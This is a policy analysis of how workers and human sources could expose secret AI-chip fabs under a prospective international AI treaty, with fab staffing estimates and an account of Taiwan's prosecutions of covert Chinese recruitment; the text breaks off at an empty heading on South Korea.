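# Workers and human sources in the detection of secret chip fabs

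## What is a secret chip fab, and why do its workers matter?

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that are 300 millimetres across in modern plants. Machines coat the wafer with a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, then repeat the process for the next layer. A wafer goes through hundreds of these steps over weeks or months before its chips are finished. Engineers measure a fab's size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. They judge its performance largely by its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

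A good yield depends on skilled people. Process engineers set up and correct one or more of the steps. Technicians, who usually have no university degree, run and maintain the machines. Field service engineers work for the toolmakers and install and repair machines in customers' fabs. Much of what these people know is tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and which written instructions do not fully convey. A state that wants a fab therefore needs experienced staff as well as equipment, and any of those staff could tell outsiders about the fab.

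A secret fab, or undeclared fab, is a chip fab that a state hides from the other parties to an international agreement on AI. No international AI agreement now in force requires states to declare their fabs, but researchers have drafted several that would, and most of these drafts depend on counting chips.

### Leading-edge, and nearly so

A leading-edge fab uses the newest manufacturing processes, which the strongest AI chips require. The industry labels each process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The notes to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that most AI chips are made with versions of a five-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and suggest that only two or three plants support it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*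 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. These plants print their finest patterns by EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light and requires machines sold only by the Dutch firm ASML. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, fast memory stacked beside it, which comes from three companies.

The line between leading-edge chips and older ones is blurred, and a state that meant to cheat would probably work close to it. Chinese chipmakers have learned to print small features with older deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes the result as slow, costly and low in yield, yet uncomfortably close to the cutting edge. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* reports that the five-nanometre process at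 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 per cent. A government that wanted a few hundred thousand chips outside a treaty might accept costs and yields that a commercial firm would struggle with, so a search that looked only for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines could miss its fab.

### Why chip tracking needs every fab

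Treaty designers focus on chips because they are the ingredient of AI that inspectors can count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising points for verification, since frontier AI needs it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

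One draft shows how the parts fit together. Under the terms that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Members would locate the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory and monitor what the chips do. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. (The H100 is a processor from the American firm Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

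All of this assumes that every chip is counted. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip enters the monitored system, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards. A secret fab breaks that assumption by adding to the hidden stock every month, with no sales records or shipping documents for anyone to check.

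Even a small fab would matter. Suppose a secret fab starts 1,000 wafers a month. A large commercial plant starts tens of thousands, and the industry would regard the smaller plant as a pilot line. If each wafer had room for 60 large AI processors and a fifth of them worked, the fab would produce 12,000 working processors a month. If each one matched an H100, at roughly 10^15 operations a second, and ran at 40 per cent of that speed, a single month's output could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about two and a half days. At the H100's 2025 price, the fab would be producing about $375 million worth of forbidden hardware each month. This estimate is optimistic for the violator, who would also need memory, packaging, networking and a building to put the machines in.

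Finding the chips after they leave the fab would be harder than finding the fab. Scher and Thiergart point out that stray AI chips are difficult to tell from other computers at a distance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. The fab is the last place where all the chips are together, along with many people who know something about them.

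### Three secrets

A state with a secret fab may need to hide that the fab exists, what it makes, and how much it makes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly distinguishes three ways a state could secretly produce AI chips: at a fab it never declared, on undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or on declared machines whose output it under-reports. The paper mostly proposes physical checks, such as satellite searches for signs of construction, inspections that compare a building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and monitoring at the gate for machines going in and chips coming out. Workers can also reveal each of these secrets, though different workers know different ones.

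The largest group knows that the fab exists, and includes builders, electricians, delivery drivers and the families who moved with engineers for the job. Any of them could reveal the site without understanding how chips are made. But their knowledge is much less useful if the state has a cover story. A country with dozens of legitimate fabs can admit to one more and say that it makes chips for cars.

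The important secret is then what the fab makes, and fewer people know it. A process engineer can tell from the fineness of the patterns roughly which generation of chip the line can produce, but not whether the chips are for AI or for phones. According to the notes to *Article VI*, AI chips are distinguished by specialised circuits for multiplying matrices and a large amount of high-bandwidth memory. Workers attach the memory to the processor only during packaging, so someone on the packaging line may understand the product better than the people who printed the wafer.

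Analysts can sometimes uncover this secret from a product, without an insider's help. After the Chinese electronics company Huawei sold a phone with a seven-nanometre chip, *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, used the phone to assess the state of Chinese chipmaking. A secret AI fab's chips would go straight to the state's own data centres, where no analyst could buy one and take it apart, so outsiders would depend more heavily on human sources.

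Output is the hardest of the three to learn from one witness, because a technician sees only a few machines on one shift, while planners and yield engineers see the totals. Output depends on both the number of wafers and the yield. In the example above, 1,000 wafers a month give 12,000 chips at a yield of 20 per cent and 48,000 at 80 per cent. Output also has to be checked at fabs that a state has openly declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes on-site inspections to compare real with declared capacity, and warns that inspectors without highly specialised expertise may miss a violation. An engineer from the plant could help inspectors by telling them where to look.

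Managers can exploit these differences through compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information their task requires. This should hide the product and the output better than it hides the site, because everyone who works at the site knows it exists.

### Four channels

A human source is a person whose knowledge reaches an outside government, inspector or journalist, whether or not the person knows it. Scher and Thiergart list spies, whistleblowers, interviews by international authorities and unintentional leaks as ways to gain confidence that no secret chip production is under way. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include whistleblower protection as a way to find hidden computing capacity, four include human intelligence and interviews, and only two include monitoring where researchers work.

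Spies here are agents whom a foreign intelligence service recruits inside the programme. Defectors, insiders who leave a state and tell another what they know, belong in the same category because both deal with a government in secret. A well-placed agent could reveal all three secrets, and is the only kind of source an outside government can return to with follow-up questions. A defector's knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. Governments can't easily use information from either in public, because evidence precise enough to persuade other states may also identify the source.

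Both can also be wrong. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that the search for covert AI projects might borrow from past searches for covert weapons programmes, and cites the 2004 British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. That review covered successes, including the exposure of Libya's programme, but also Iraq, where human sources had described weapons that did not exist. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, expects AI to make human sources more valuable but also harder to meet in secret. AI could flood analysts with disinformation and weaken secure electronic communication, which would increase the need for human sources, but counterintelligence services could also use it to predict where case officers will meet their agents.

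A whistleblower reports a violation to an authority or the public without having been recruited to do so. Whistleblowers can reveal facts that nobody thought to ask about, including the existence of an unknown site. Scher and Thiergart would encourage them with guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. However, an anonymous message is hard to test, and a false one is easy to send. Such a message may justify an inspection, but it proves very little until someone has checked it. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that a country has no secret fab or that its workers are too afraid to report one.

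Inspectors can interview only people whose names they have and whom the state allows them to meet. Interviews are therefore a good way to learn what a declared fab makes and how much, but weak evidence of whether an undeclared one exists. They can still point to a secret fab indirectly, if several engineers mention colleagues who left for jobs that no one can identify. Because the state will have had time to coach its staff, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends sponsoring research into lie detection as an added layer of screening.

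The traces that workers leave by accident include job adverts, professional profiles, changes of address and salaries paid by a front company (a firm that hides who really owns it or pays its staff). Outsiders can collect many of these without permission or risk to anyone. Traces can point to a place and a date, or show that people with a certain skill are gathering somewhere. They rarely show what a plant makes, because a legal fab hires the same specialists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that open sources will work mainly against rule-breakers who are not trying to hide. The prediction concerns AI researchers, but a state that conceals a fab will also censor its job adverts.

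### How hard would it be to hide one?

Scher and Thiergart think that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. They say this in a short note on one entry in a long catalogue of verification methods, and they do not estimate how many workers would know or how likely each would be to speak. Their assessment also concerns a whole supply chain, and a state that could draw wafers, chemicals and spare parts from its declared industry would only have to hide the fab. Elsewhere they say that tracking critical components such as EUV machines probably makes it feasible to prevent covert production for years, unless other ways of making chips become viable. They worry most that highly capable AI could be used to find such a way.

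Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, reach a similar view of the present by different reasoning. They argue that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because plants of the necessary size and complexity are infeasible to build in secret, and that this will probably hold for some years. They worry about the compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, which falls as algorithms improve. As it falls, a violator needs fewer or weaker chips, a simpler fab can make them, and at some point hiding that fab becomes feasible. They give no number of wafers or workers for that point.

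They add, as reassurance, that at any given threshold a fab is larger and easier to find than the data centre a violator would need, so the search for hidden data centres fails first. This is right at any single moment but less convincing over time, because a data centre holds a fixed number of chips while a fab keeps producing them. With only 100 wafer starts a month and the same poor yield as before, a hidden line would add more than 14,000 processors in a year.

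The Manhattan Project is an argument against relying on workers to reveal a secret fab. This American programme to build the atomic bomb employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the FBI checked the background of each of them. Most of the public learned of it only when the first bomb fell. If a democracy could hide a project that large from most of its public in wartime, a state that controls its press and its citizens' passports might be able to hide a fab, which has a smaller workforce and a product that attracts less attention. A new fab also would not stand out in a country that is building many. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes a state-backed network of Huawei fabs that is expanding rapidly and actively circumvents American export controls.

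These examples are weaker evidence than they first seem. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that publishes a newsletter, so the Huawei network was hardly secret once its readers had heard of it. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from newspapers and from Germany, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside it, and a party checking compliance with a treaty is in a position similar to that of the Soviets. AI Frontiers itself describes insiders as the leakiest part of any secret project.

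The rest of the objection concerns proof. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a July 2026 post, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects. A reader's comment on the post quotes the group's estimate that China, with a year's head start on an agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That estimate is about diverting chips, not making them in secret, but the quantities are comparable. In a year, the 1,000-wafer fab described above would add the equivalent of about 0.7 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Unambiguous evidence is also a high standard. One frightened technician can give a rival government good reason to suspect a fab without providing anything that would convince a third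 country.

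## How many people does a leading-edge fab need?

A large commercial fab employs two or three thousand people. The smallest useful secret fab would need about 340, not counting the people who built it, according to the estimate later in this section. The fullest public record comes from Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC has been building leading-edge fabs since 2021. In July 2026, when only one of its fabs was producing chips, the site employed more than 3,500 people, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

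### Building the shell and filling it

Construction takes more people than any later stage. TSMC (2022) credited over 10,000 construction workers with helping to build the Arizona site. Different trades come and go as the work moves from concrete to pipes to cleanrooms, so more people see the site overall than are there on any one day. CHIPS for America's *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024) projected more than 20,000 separate construction jobs over five years for three fabs.

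Most of these workers don't need training in chips, but the people who direct them do. Fortune (2024) profiled a team from the contractor Kajima building a fab in Hokkaido for Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that aims to make two-nanometre chips. The team had worked together for more than twenty years and was close to retirement. Kajima ran shuttle buses in Hokkaido because workers' cars had jammed the roads on an earlier project in Kumamoto.

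Field service engineers then assemble and test the machines, while pipefitters and electricians connect each one to power, gases, very pure water and exhaust. Builders finished the structure of TSMC's second Arizona fab in 2025, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that TSMC would not start moving machines in until the last quarter of 2026. Volume production should follow in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

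Workers who can install fab equipment may be scarcer than construction workers. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the company's first Arizona fab would start mass production in 2025 instead of late 2024 because the state lacked workers with the expertise to install equipment. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that a construction union called the claim offensive. TSMC assigned about 500 Taiwanese workers to the job, then agreed with the unions to bring in foreign workers only for their specialised experience (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC and Arizona labor unions come to agreement*). The fab still reached volume production in late 2024, so either the specialists made up the lost time or the shortage was milder than Liu had said.

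### Copying a process

A fab full of working machines still can't make chips until engineers have set up the process, which means finding settings for hundreds of steps that work together. TSMC already had such a process in Taiwan and had only to move it. It hired its first 250 Arizona employees by April 2021, more than three years before volume production. Nearly 100 employees and family members had by then arrived in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, where the recruits would spend 12 to 18 months beside mentors in a five-nanometre fab, according to GPEC's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees* (2021). (GPEC is the Greater Phoenix Economic Council.)

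TSMC then sent experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona. Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025) reported that a little over half of the site's 3,000 employees were American hires, and that most of the others were Taiwanese on temporary postings to train them. That suggests roughly a thousand trainers, even though TSMC was already running the same process in Taiwan.

Rapidus is a better guide to a country that has no leading-edge process of its own. It partnered with IBM, which had developed a two-nanometre process in Albany, New York, and initially sent seven engineers there. The number had reached around 100 by March 2024 (Government of Japan, 2024), and *"Samsung, Step Aside"* in The Asia Business Daily reported a plan for 200, about half of them working on production processes. According to Japan's economy ministry, METI, the process will move from Albany to a pilot line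 in Hokkaido, with mass production starting in fiscal 2027 at the earliest. That is about five years from the partnership to mass production, with IBM's help and openly purchased EUV machines. A secret project would have neither advantage, though one run by a country with an established chipmaker could start with that company's engineers.

### What experienced engineers know about yield

The first wafers from a new line usually contain few working chips. Engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by finding and removing the causes of defects one at a time. If fatal defects land at random, the yield is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

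A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 20 per cent of these processors would work, and with 0.1, about 45 per cent. Halving the defects would therefore raise the output of the 1,000-wafer fab in the previous section from 12,000 processors a month to about 27,000. Even at the higher defect rate, 82 per cent of phone chips measuring 1 square centimetre would work, so a team good enough to make phone chips could still lose four out of five AI processors. Real losses are smaller because designers can rescue some damaged processors by switching off the faulty parts.

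Much of the tacit knowledge in a fab concerns where defects come from. Suppose the failed chips form a ring near the edge of the wafer. The cause could be a worn part in an etching machine, a film that thins towards the rim, or a worn polishing pad. It may also lie in how the three machines interact, even if each is running within its own limits, and the etching machine's manual covers only that machine. An engineer who has seen the same ring before knows which machine to open first. A newcomer can find the answer by experiment, but each full trial takes weeks or months because the wafers must go through the remaining steps before the chips can be tested.

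TSMC plans its training around this kind of learning. According to its annual report, the planned mix is 70 per cent experience, 20 per cent feedback and guidance, and 10 per cent courses. The company's employees have stayed 8.9 years on average, so newcomers have plenty of experienced colleagues to learn from. A new site has to make up for a lack of such colleagues. TSMC's American employees averaged 198 hours of training in 2025, compared with 87 for its Taiwanese employees, according to its sustainability report. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) also describes a long learning curve for fab workers in the United States, where many leave before they complete it.

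TSMC's Arizona site shows that people can carry this knowledge to a new place. In *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*, the site's president, Castanares, says its yield is comparable to that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. The site had Taiwanese trainers and a parent company that had already solved most of the problems. Software that records engineers' experience may eventually replace some of them, but for now a secret fab would need several people who had raised yield somewhere else.

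### Running day and night

Once the yield is acceptable, most of the work is watching, adjusting and repairing. Automated carriers move the wafers in a modern fab, so few people handle them. TSMC (2025) advertised for several kinds of technician in Arizona:

- Process technicians monitor the wafers and respond to alarms.
- Manufacturing specialists run the automated systems from a command centre.
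- Mask technicians look after the plates that carry the patterns for printing.
- Equipment technicians maintain and repair the machines.
- Facilities technicians keep the building running, with separate jobs for gases and chemicals, water, air handling, instruments, and electricity.

These jobs require at most a high-school diploma or some experience of machine maintenance, followed by 2 to 12 months of training. Engineers have degrees and take longer to train. They also make up a large share of the workforce. About half of TSMC's 90,557 employees at the end of 2025 were professionals, and only 28 per cent were technicians.

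Arizona's technicians work 12-hour shifts, three days one week and four the next, which averages 42 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes four people. Covering for holidays, illness and training raises the number to about four and a half.

### Why headcounts give no clean ratio

Dividing staff by wafers gives a crude estimate of how many people a small fab needs. TSMC expects its Arizona site to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. If the first fab accounts for 20,000 of them, its 3,000 employees come to 150 people for every 1,000 wafers a month. The whole company shipped 15 million wafers in 2025, or 1.25 million a month, and its ratio is only 72 people per 1,000. By these ratios, the 1,000-wafer fab would need between 72 and 150 people.

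Neither figure is a good estimate of the staff a leading-edge fab needs. The Arizona staff includes trainers who will go home and people hired early for fabs that have not opened. In July 2026 the first fab was increasing production, the second was waiting for machines and the site for the fourth was being prepared. TSMC does not publish how many employees belong to each fab. The company-wide figure includes researchers and office staff, and many of the company's wafers are made with older, simpler processes. Headcounts also omit contractors, including the more than 1,800 outside guards TSMC used in 2025.

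TSMC's staffing plans for Arizona have been steadier than its actual staffing. The plans work out at between 1,500 and 2,250 people per building, but the first fab opened with 3,000. TSMC expected 2,000 jobs for one fab in 2021 and 4,500 for two in 2022, according to Evertiq's *TSMC vows to bring 4,500 direct jobs to Arizona*. By 2025 the figure was 6,000 for three, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix*. The latest projection, in Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026), is over 18,000 people at the finished site, which the City of Phoenix describes as 12 facilities, including packaging plants.

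Tainan suggests a reason, since new plants there can share specialists, laboratories and managers with their neighbours. TSMC already had more than 10,000 employees in Tainan when it was building the first three phases of Fab 18, and it expected more than 14,000 once they were in volume production, according to a company statement copied by TechPowerUp. That is about 1,300 more for each phase, less than half of what Arizona needed for its first fab. Using a less advanced process seems to reduce staffing only slightly. TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* forecasts around 2,000 jobs at a German plant that will not be leading-edge.

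A country that hid a fab beside a declared one could borrow staff from the declared fab and keep the hidden fab's own crew small, but the borrowed staff would then know about the hidden fab.

### A minimum crew

A fab's staff does not shrink in proportion to its output, because each type of machine needs its own specialists. Someone who repairs etching machines can't safely take apart a lithography machine. A breakdown at night stops the line whether the fab processes 30 wafers a day or 700, and toxic gases and cleanroom air need attention even when no wafers are moving.

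The table below estimates the crew needed for 1,000 wafer starts a month. It divides the machines into 12 areas, such as lithography, etching, film deposition, cleaning and polishing. The staffing levels are deliberately lean assumptions, and no data from an operating plant confirms them.

| Group | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and process technicians | 2 posts in each of 12 areas, 4.5 people per post | 108 |
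| Control room | 4 posts, 4.5 people per post | 18 |
| Facilities technicians | 5 posts, 4.5 people per post | 23 |
| Guards and safety staff | 4 posts, 4.5 people per post | 18 |
| Process engineers | 4 in each area, mostly by day | 48 |
| Equipment engineers | 2 in each area, mostly by day | 24 |
| Yield engineers, and engineers who fit the steps together | Mostly by day | 30 |
| Measurement, defect analysis and chip testing | Mostly by day | 15 |
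| Repair specialists with a toolmaker's level of skill | On call | 20 |
| Managers, planners, buyers and computer staff | By day | 35 |
| **Total** | | **339** |

If Arizona's first fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, this crew would handle a twentieth as many wafers with about a ninth of the staff. As a rough check, Rapidus planned to have about 100 engineers in Albany working on production processes alone, and the table has 102 process, equipment and yield engineers.

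The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If technicians each covered two areas and managers accepted long stoppages, 200 people might be enough. A crew that was still learning, or that had to make its own spare parts because no toolmaker would sell them, might need 700 people. The table also leaves out packaging, memory, mask-making and chip design. A state could give much of that work to declared companies, whose employees might not know where the wafers came from.

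Cutting output further, by a factor of ten to 100 wafers a month, would reduce the staff by little more than a quarter, to about 240, even if the fab ran its machines in a single shift on weekdays. Guards and facilities technicians would still have to be there at night. The 28 other shift posts would need about 31 people instead of 126, but the engineers would still have as many different steps to handle. The chips would also take much longer to finish, and some wafers would spoil because certain steps have to follow one another within hours.

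The number of people who had ever worked at the fab would grow for as long as it ran, because it would have to train replacements for staff who left. TSMC's staff turnover was 2.9 per cent in 2025, which is unusually low for the industry. At that rate, a crew of 339 would lose about ten people a year.

### Where the training happens

Arizona's engineers come mostly from universities, especially Arizona State, which has created new microelectronics programmes to meet the demand. A secret project could recruit this way with little risk if its country had a legal chip industry, because degree courses train people for every fab in the country and the course list doesn't show which one they will join. In a country with no such industry, a sudden increase in students of semiconductor processing would need an explanation.

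Courses tied to one employer are much harder to hide. TSMC and the local community colleges run a 10-day introductory course for technicians, and TSMC has a publicly registered apprenticeship that began with eight people. Its summer internships grew from 16 students in 2023 to nearly 200 in 2025, from 60 colleges, according to AZ Big Media. Those students go back to campus and talk about their summer. A secret fab would have to train its technicians on site or hire ones already trained at a declared fab.

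The most valuable training is a long placement in a working fab, but when it takes place abroad it is also the most visible to outsiders. The hosts in Tainan and Albany knew who the visitors were, what they studied and which plant they were preparing for. Once an agreement was in force, a host company could ask where its former trainees had gone. A state planning ahead might send trainees abroad before it signed, but their skills would become outdated as leading-edge technology advanced.

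Placing trainees in a declared fab at home avoids the need for a foreign host. They would look like any other new employees, and moving them afterwards might attract little attention in a large company. TSMC recorded 33,483 internal transfers in 2025, and a secret crew of 339 would have been about 1% of them. Yield engineers would be harder to move quietly, because colleagues at their old plants would notice their absence and still want to call them with questions.

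## Where do new fabs recruit engineers, and what have prosecutions shown?

New chipmakers recruit from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix because few other companies employ people who have raised the yield of an advanced production line. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, had 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity in 2022, according to the Taipei Times. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, lead the market for DRAM, the working memory of most computers, and for the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. New chipmakers also recruit from toolmakers such as ASML.

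The Chinese memory maker CXMT shows how much time a newcomer can save. Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing an 18-nanometre DRAM process, which it completed in 2016. CXMT started up in Hefei that year, hired Samsung engineers from the beginning, and in 2023 became the fourth company to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 10 per cent of global DRAM revenue (박, 2026, *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로*). South Korean prosecutors say that CXMT also used stolen documents, so hiring alone does not explain its speed.

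When a fab recruits engineers abroad, foreign police have a chance to notice. Taiwan and South Korea both treat the loss of chip engineers as a security problem, and their investigations are the closest thing to a test of whether covert hiring is discovered.

### How the hiring works

Recruiters usually begin by offering higher pay. The president of Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker, said in 2018 that Chinese competitors were offering some of his engineers three to five times their salaries. He said they would typically lure a manager first, who would then recruit former colleagues. Bitmain, a Beijing company that designs chips for mining cryptocurrency, allegedly recruited the same way. Prosecutors told the Taipei Times that it made a Taiwanese engineer chairman of a new company, and that he brought in people from his old firm and formed a headhunting team. One of Bitmain's Taiwanese units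 reportedly hired 200 research engineers in 2018 alone, at double the normal local pay, and the headhunters advertised openly on Taiwanese job sites.

Chinese companies need the Taiwanese government's approval to operate or recruit on the island, so many hide who they are. According to investigators cited in Blanchard (2025), *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*, some companies pose as Taiwanese or foreign firms, some send headhunters to work with local employment agencies, and others open offices without disclosing them. SMIC allegedly hired through a subsidiary that posed as a Samoan company.

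Companies can hide their Chinese backing even from the engineers they recruit. In 2020 a chip designer in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, took a job at Blue Ocean Smart System for $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average. He believed that the company was American, then noticed that everyone in his weekly meetings was in the Chinese city of Nanjing. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards 2026) retells his story from an investigation by the news site Rest of World. A lawyer for more than a dozen people summoned by investigators said that some of them struggled to prove they had no way of checking who funded their employer. Such employees can say little about who is behind a project, but they can still describe the work.

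Front companies also need a way to receive money. Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking machines, allegedly moved 26 engineers from its Taiwan office to a front company and funded it through "agency fees". Canaan, another designer of mining chips, allegedly paid a Taiwanese company $15.42 million in "service fees" that covered salaries and research, while the engineers uploaded their work directly to servers in Beijing (Taipei Times). In bank records, such payments would look much like a foreign customer paying a local supplier.

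A legally registered company can still recruit illegally. Fuzhou Sinoregal was registered in Taiwan but had no permission to hire research staff. According to the Taipei Times, it had reportedly paid a Taiwanese firm to hire them on its behalf since 2016.

### Taiwan's laws and raids

Taiwanese prosecutors mainly use the Cross-Strait Act, which governs relations with mainland China and bans Chinese companies from doing business in Taiwan without approval. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) explain in *Investing In... 2026* that an amendment extends the ban to Chinese-invested companies registered in third countries, and that breaking the ban can bring criminal penalties. In October 2026 prosecutors sought 18 months in prison for a man accused of running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip firm, according to Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm* (2026).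 In 2019 Taiwan raised the maximum fine for unauthorised Chinese investment from NT$600,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000).

The National Security Act carries much heavier penalties. Since it was amended in 2022, anyone who steals a "national core" technology for a foreign power faces up to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million. These technologies include chipmaking processes more advanced than 14 nanometres.

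Trade-secret theft is harder to prove than operating without a permit. Edwards reports that the prosecutors' office in Hsinchu brings charges in about 70 per cent of its cases of illegal operation but only about 20 per cent of its trade-secret cases. A treaty that required states to register chip facilities or specialists would give inspectors a similarly simple breach to look for, namely failure to register.

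Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, which resembles the American FBI, set up a task force on covert recruitment in 2020. It had investigated more than 100 cases by March 2025, according to Blanchard, and 166 by September 2026, according to Edwards. The later figure averages about 28 a year, which fits an investigator's estimate of 25 to 30 in the Taipei Times. Edwards reports that the bureau raided 100 companies in 2021 alone, but a bureau official said in April 2022 that it had opened inquiries into about 100 companies and had raided, or questioned the owners of, another 27. The apparent peak in 2021 may partly reflect different ways of counting.

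The bureau does much of this work in large coordinated raids. The table combines figures from Blanchard, the Taipei Times, TaiwanPlus and AFP's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026).

| Raids | Firms | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| July–August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| July–August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

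SMIC was the best-known target in March 2025. The firms searched that summer included Goertek, a major supplier to Apple, and VNET, whose shares trade in the United States. In March 2026 the targets included the chip designer SG Micro, which had allegedly hidden its Chinese funding. Across the four rounds, investigators questioned seven or eight people per firm.

Rest of World found public court records for 36 of the 166 cases, and all 36 had ended in convictions. Because Taiwanese cases enter the public record only after a judgment, these records show only that at least 22 per cent of the investigations led to a conviction. Others ended in deferred prosecution or may still be in court.

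Chinese officials and some industry analysts reject the idea that this is espionage. In 2022, a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan office called the raids politically motivated. Hui He, who leads semiconductor work in China for the research firm Omdia, told Rest of World that Chinese companies hired in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States for ordinary market reasons, much as Western and Taiwanese companies hire in China. She has a point about most of these cases, because the offence was usually the lack of a permit, and the same hiring would have been legal in many other countries.

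### Two Taiwanese indictments from 2026

In May 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted Kidder Shen, the East Asia sales director of the Chinese chip designer Novosense. They allege that Shen joined the company in 2021, rented an office in Taipei and hired four former Texas Instruments employees to handle sales and customer service. Novosense allegedly concealed the arrangement by leaving Shen and the others off Taiwan's employee insurance and paying them in US dollars through personnel firms in Singapore and Hong Kong (Focus Taiwan, *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan*, 2026).

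These methods remove the two records that would most easily connect a worker to an employer, the insurance register and the local payroll. But an experienced engineer who disappears from the insurance register while still living in Taipei is an anomaly that officials could search for. The staff also had to deal with customers, so people in the industry must have known that Novosense had an office. The company had to hide the office only from the government, and allegedly did so for about four years.

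In the second case, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager named Chen in July 2026 and requested seven years in prison. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports the prosecutors' allegation that Ding Xiaohu, a Hong Kong national working for a Chinese military office, recruited Chen through an intermediary. Between May 2023 and February 2024, Chen and Ding allegedly planned a company in China that would analyse semiconductor materials. Chen drafted a "Blue Ocean Project" to staff it with Taiwanese engineers. Nothing in the charges connects the project with Blue Ocean Smart System. Chen allegedly copied 21 TSMC documents and took them home to impress investors.

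TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered every document before any technology reached China. Prosecutors found Chen separately, while investigating a spy network that they believed Ding had built. They searched five places on 28 May 2026, about three years after the planning had allegedly begun. Ding died before prosecutors could charge him. The accounts of this case and Shen's come from prosecutors' indictments, not verdicts.

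Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* describes Chen's case as the first under the National Security Act to involve an alleged attempt to leak core chip technology to China. Prosecutors had first used the act's 2022 provisions on core technologies in August 2025, against three current and former TSMC employees accused of trying to leak data on the company's two-nanometre process. They later charged the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, with failing to prevent it. TaiwanPlus has since reported final prison sentences for two former TSMC employees over trade secrets. Resilience Media notes that the TSMC cases made public before Chen's mostly concerned Japanese and American firms. Because a country's allies also want its engineers, it is harder to tell whether an engineer has been approached by a secret programme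 or by a competitor.

### South Korea and CXMT

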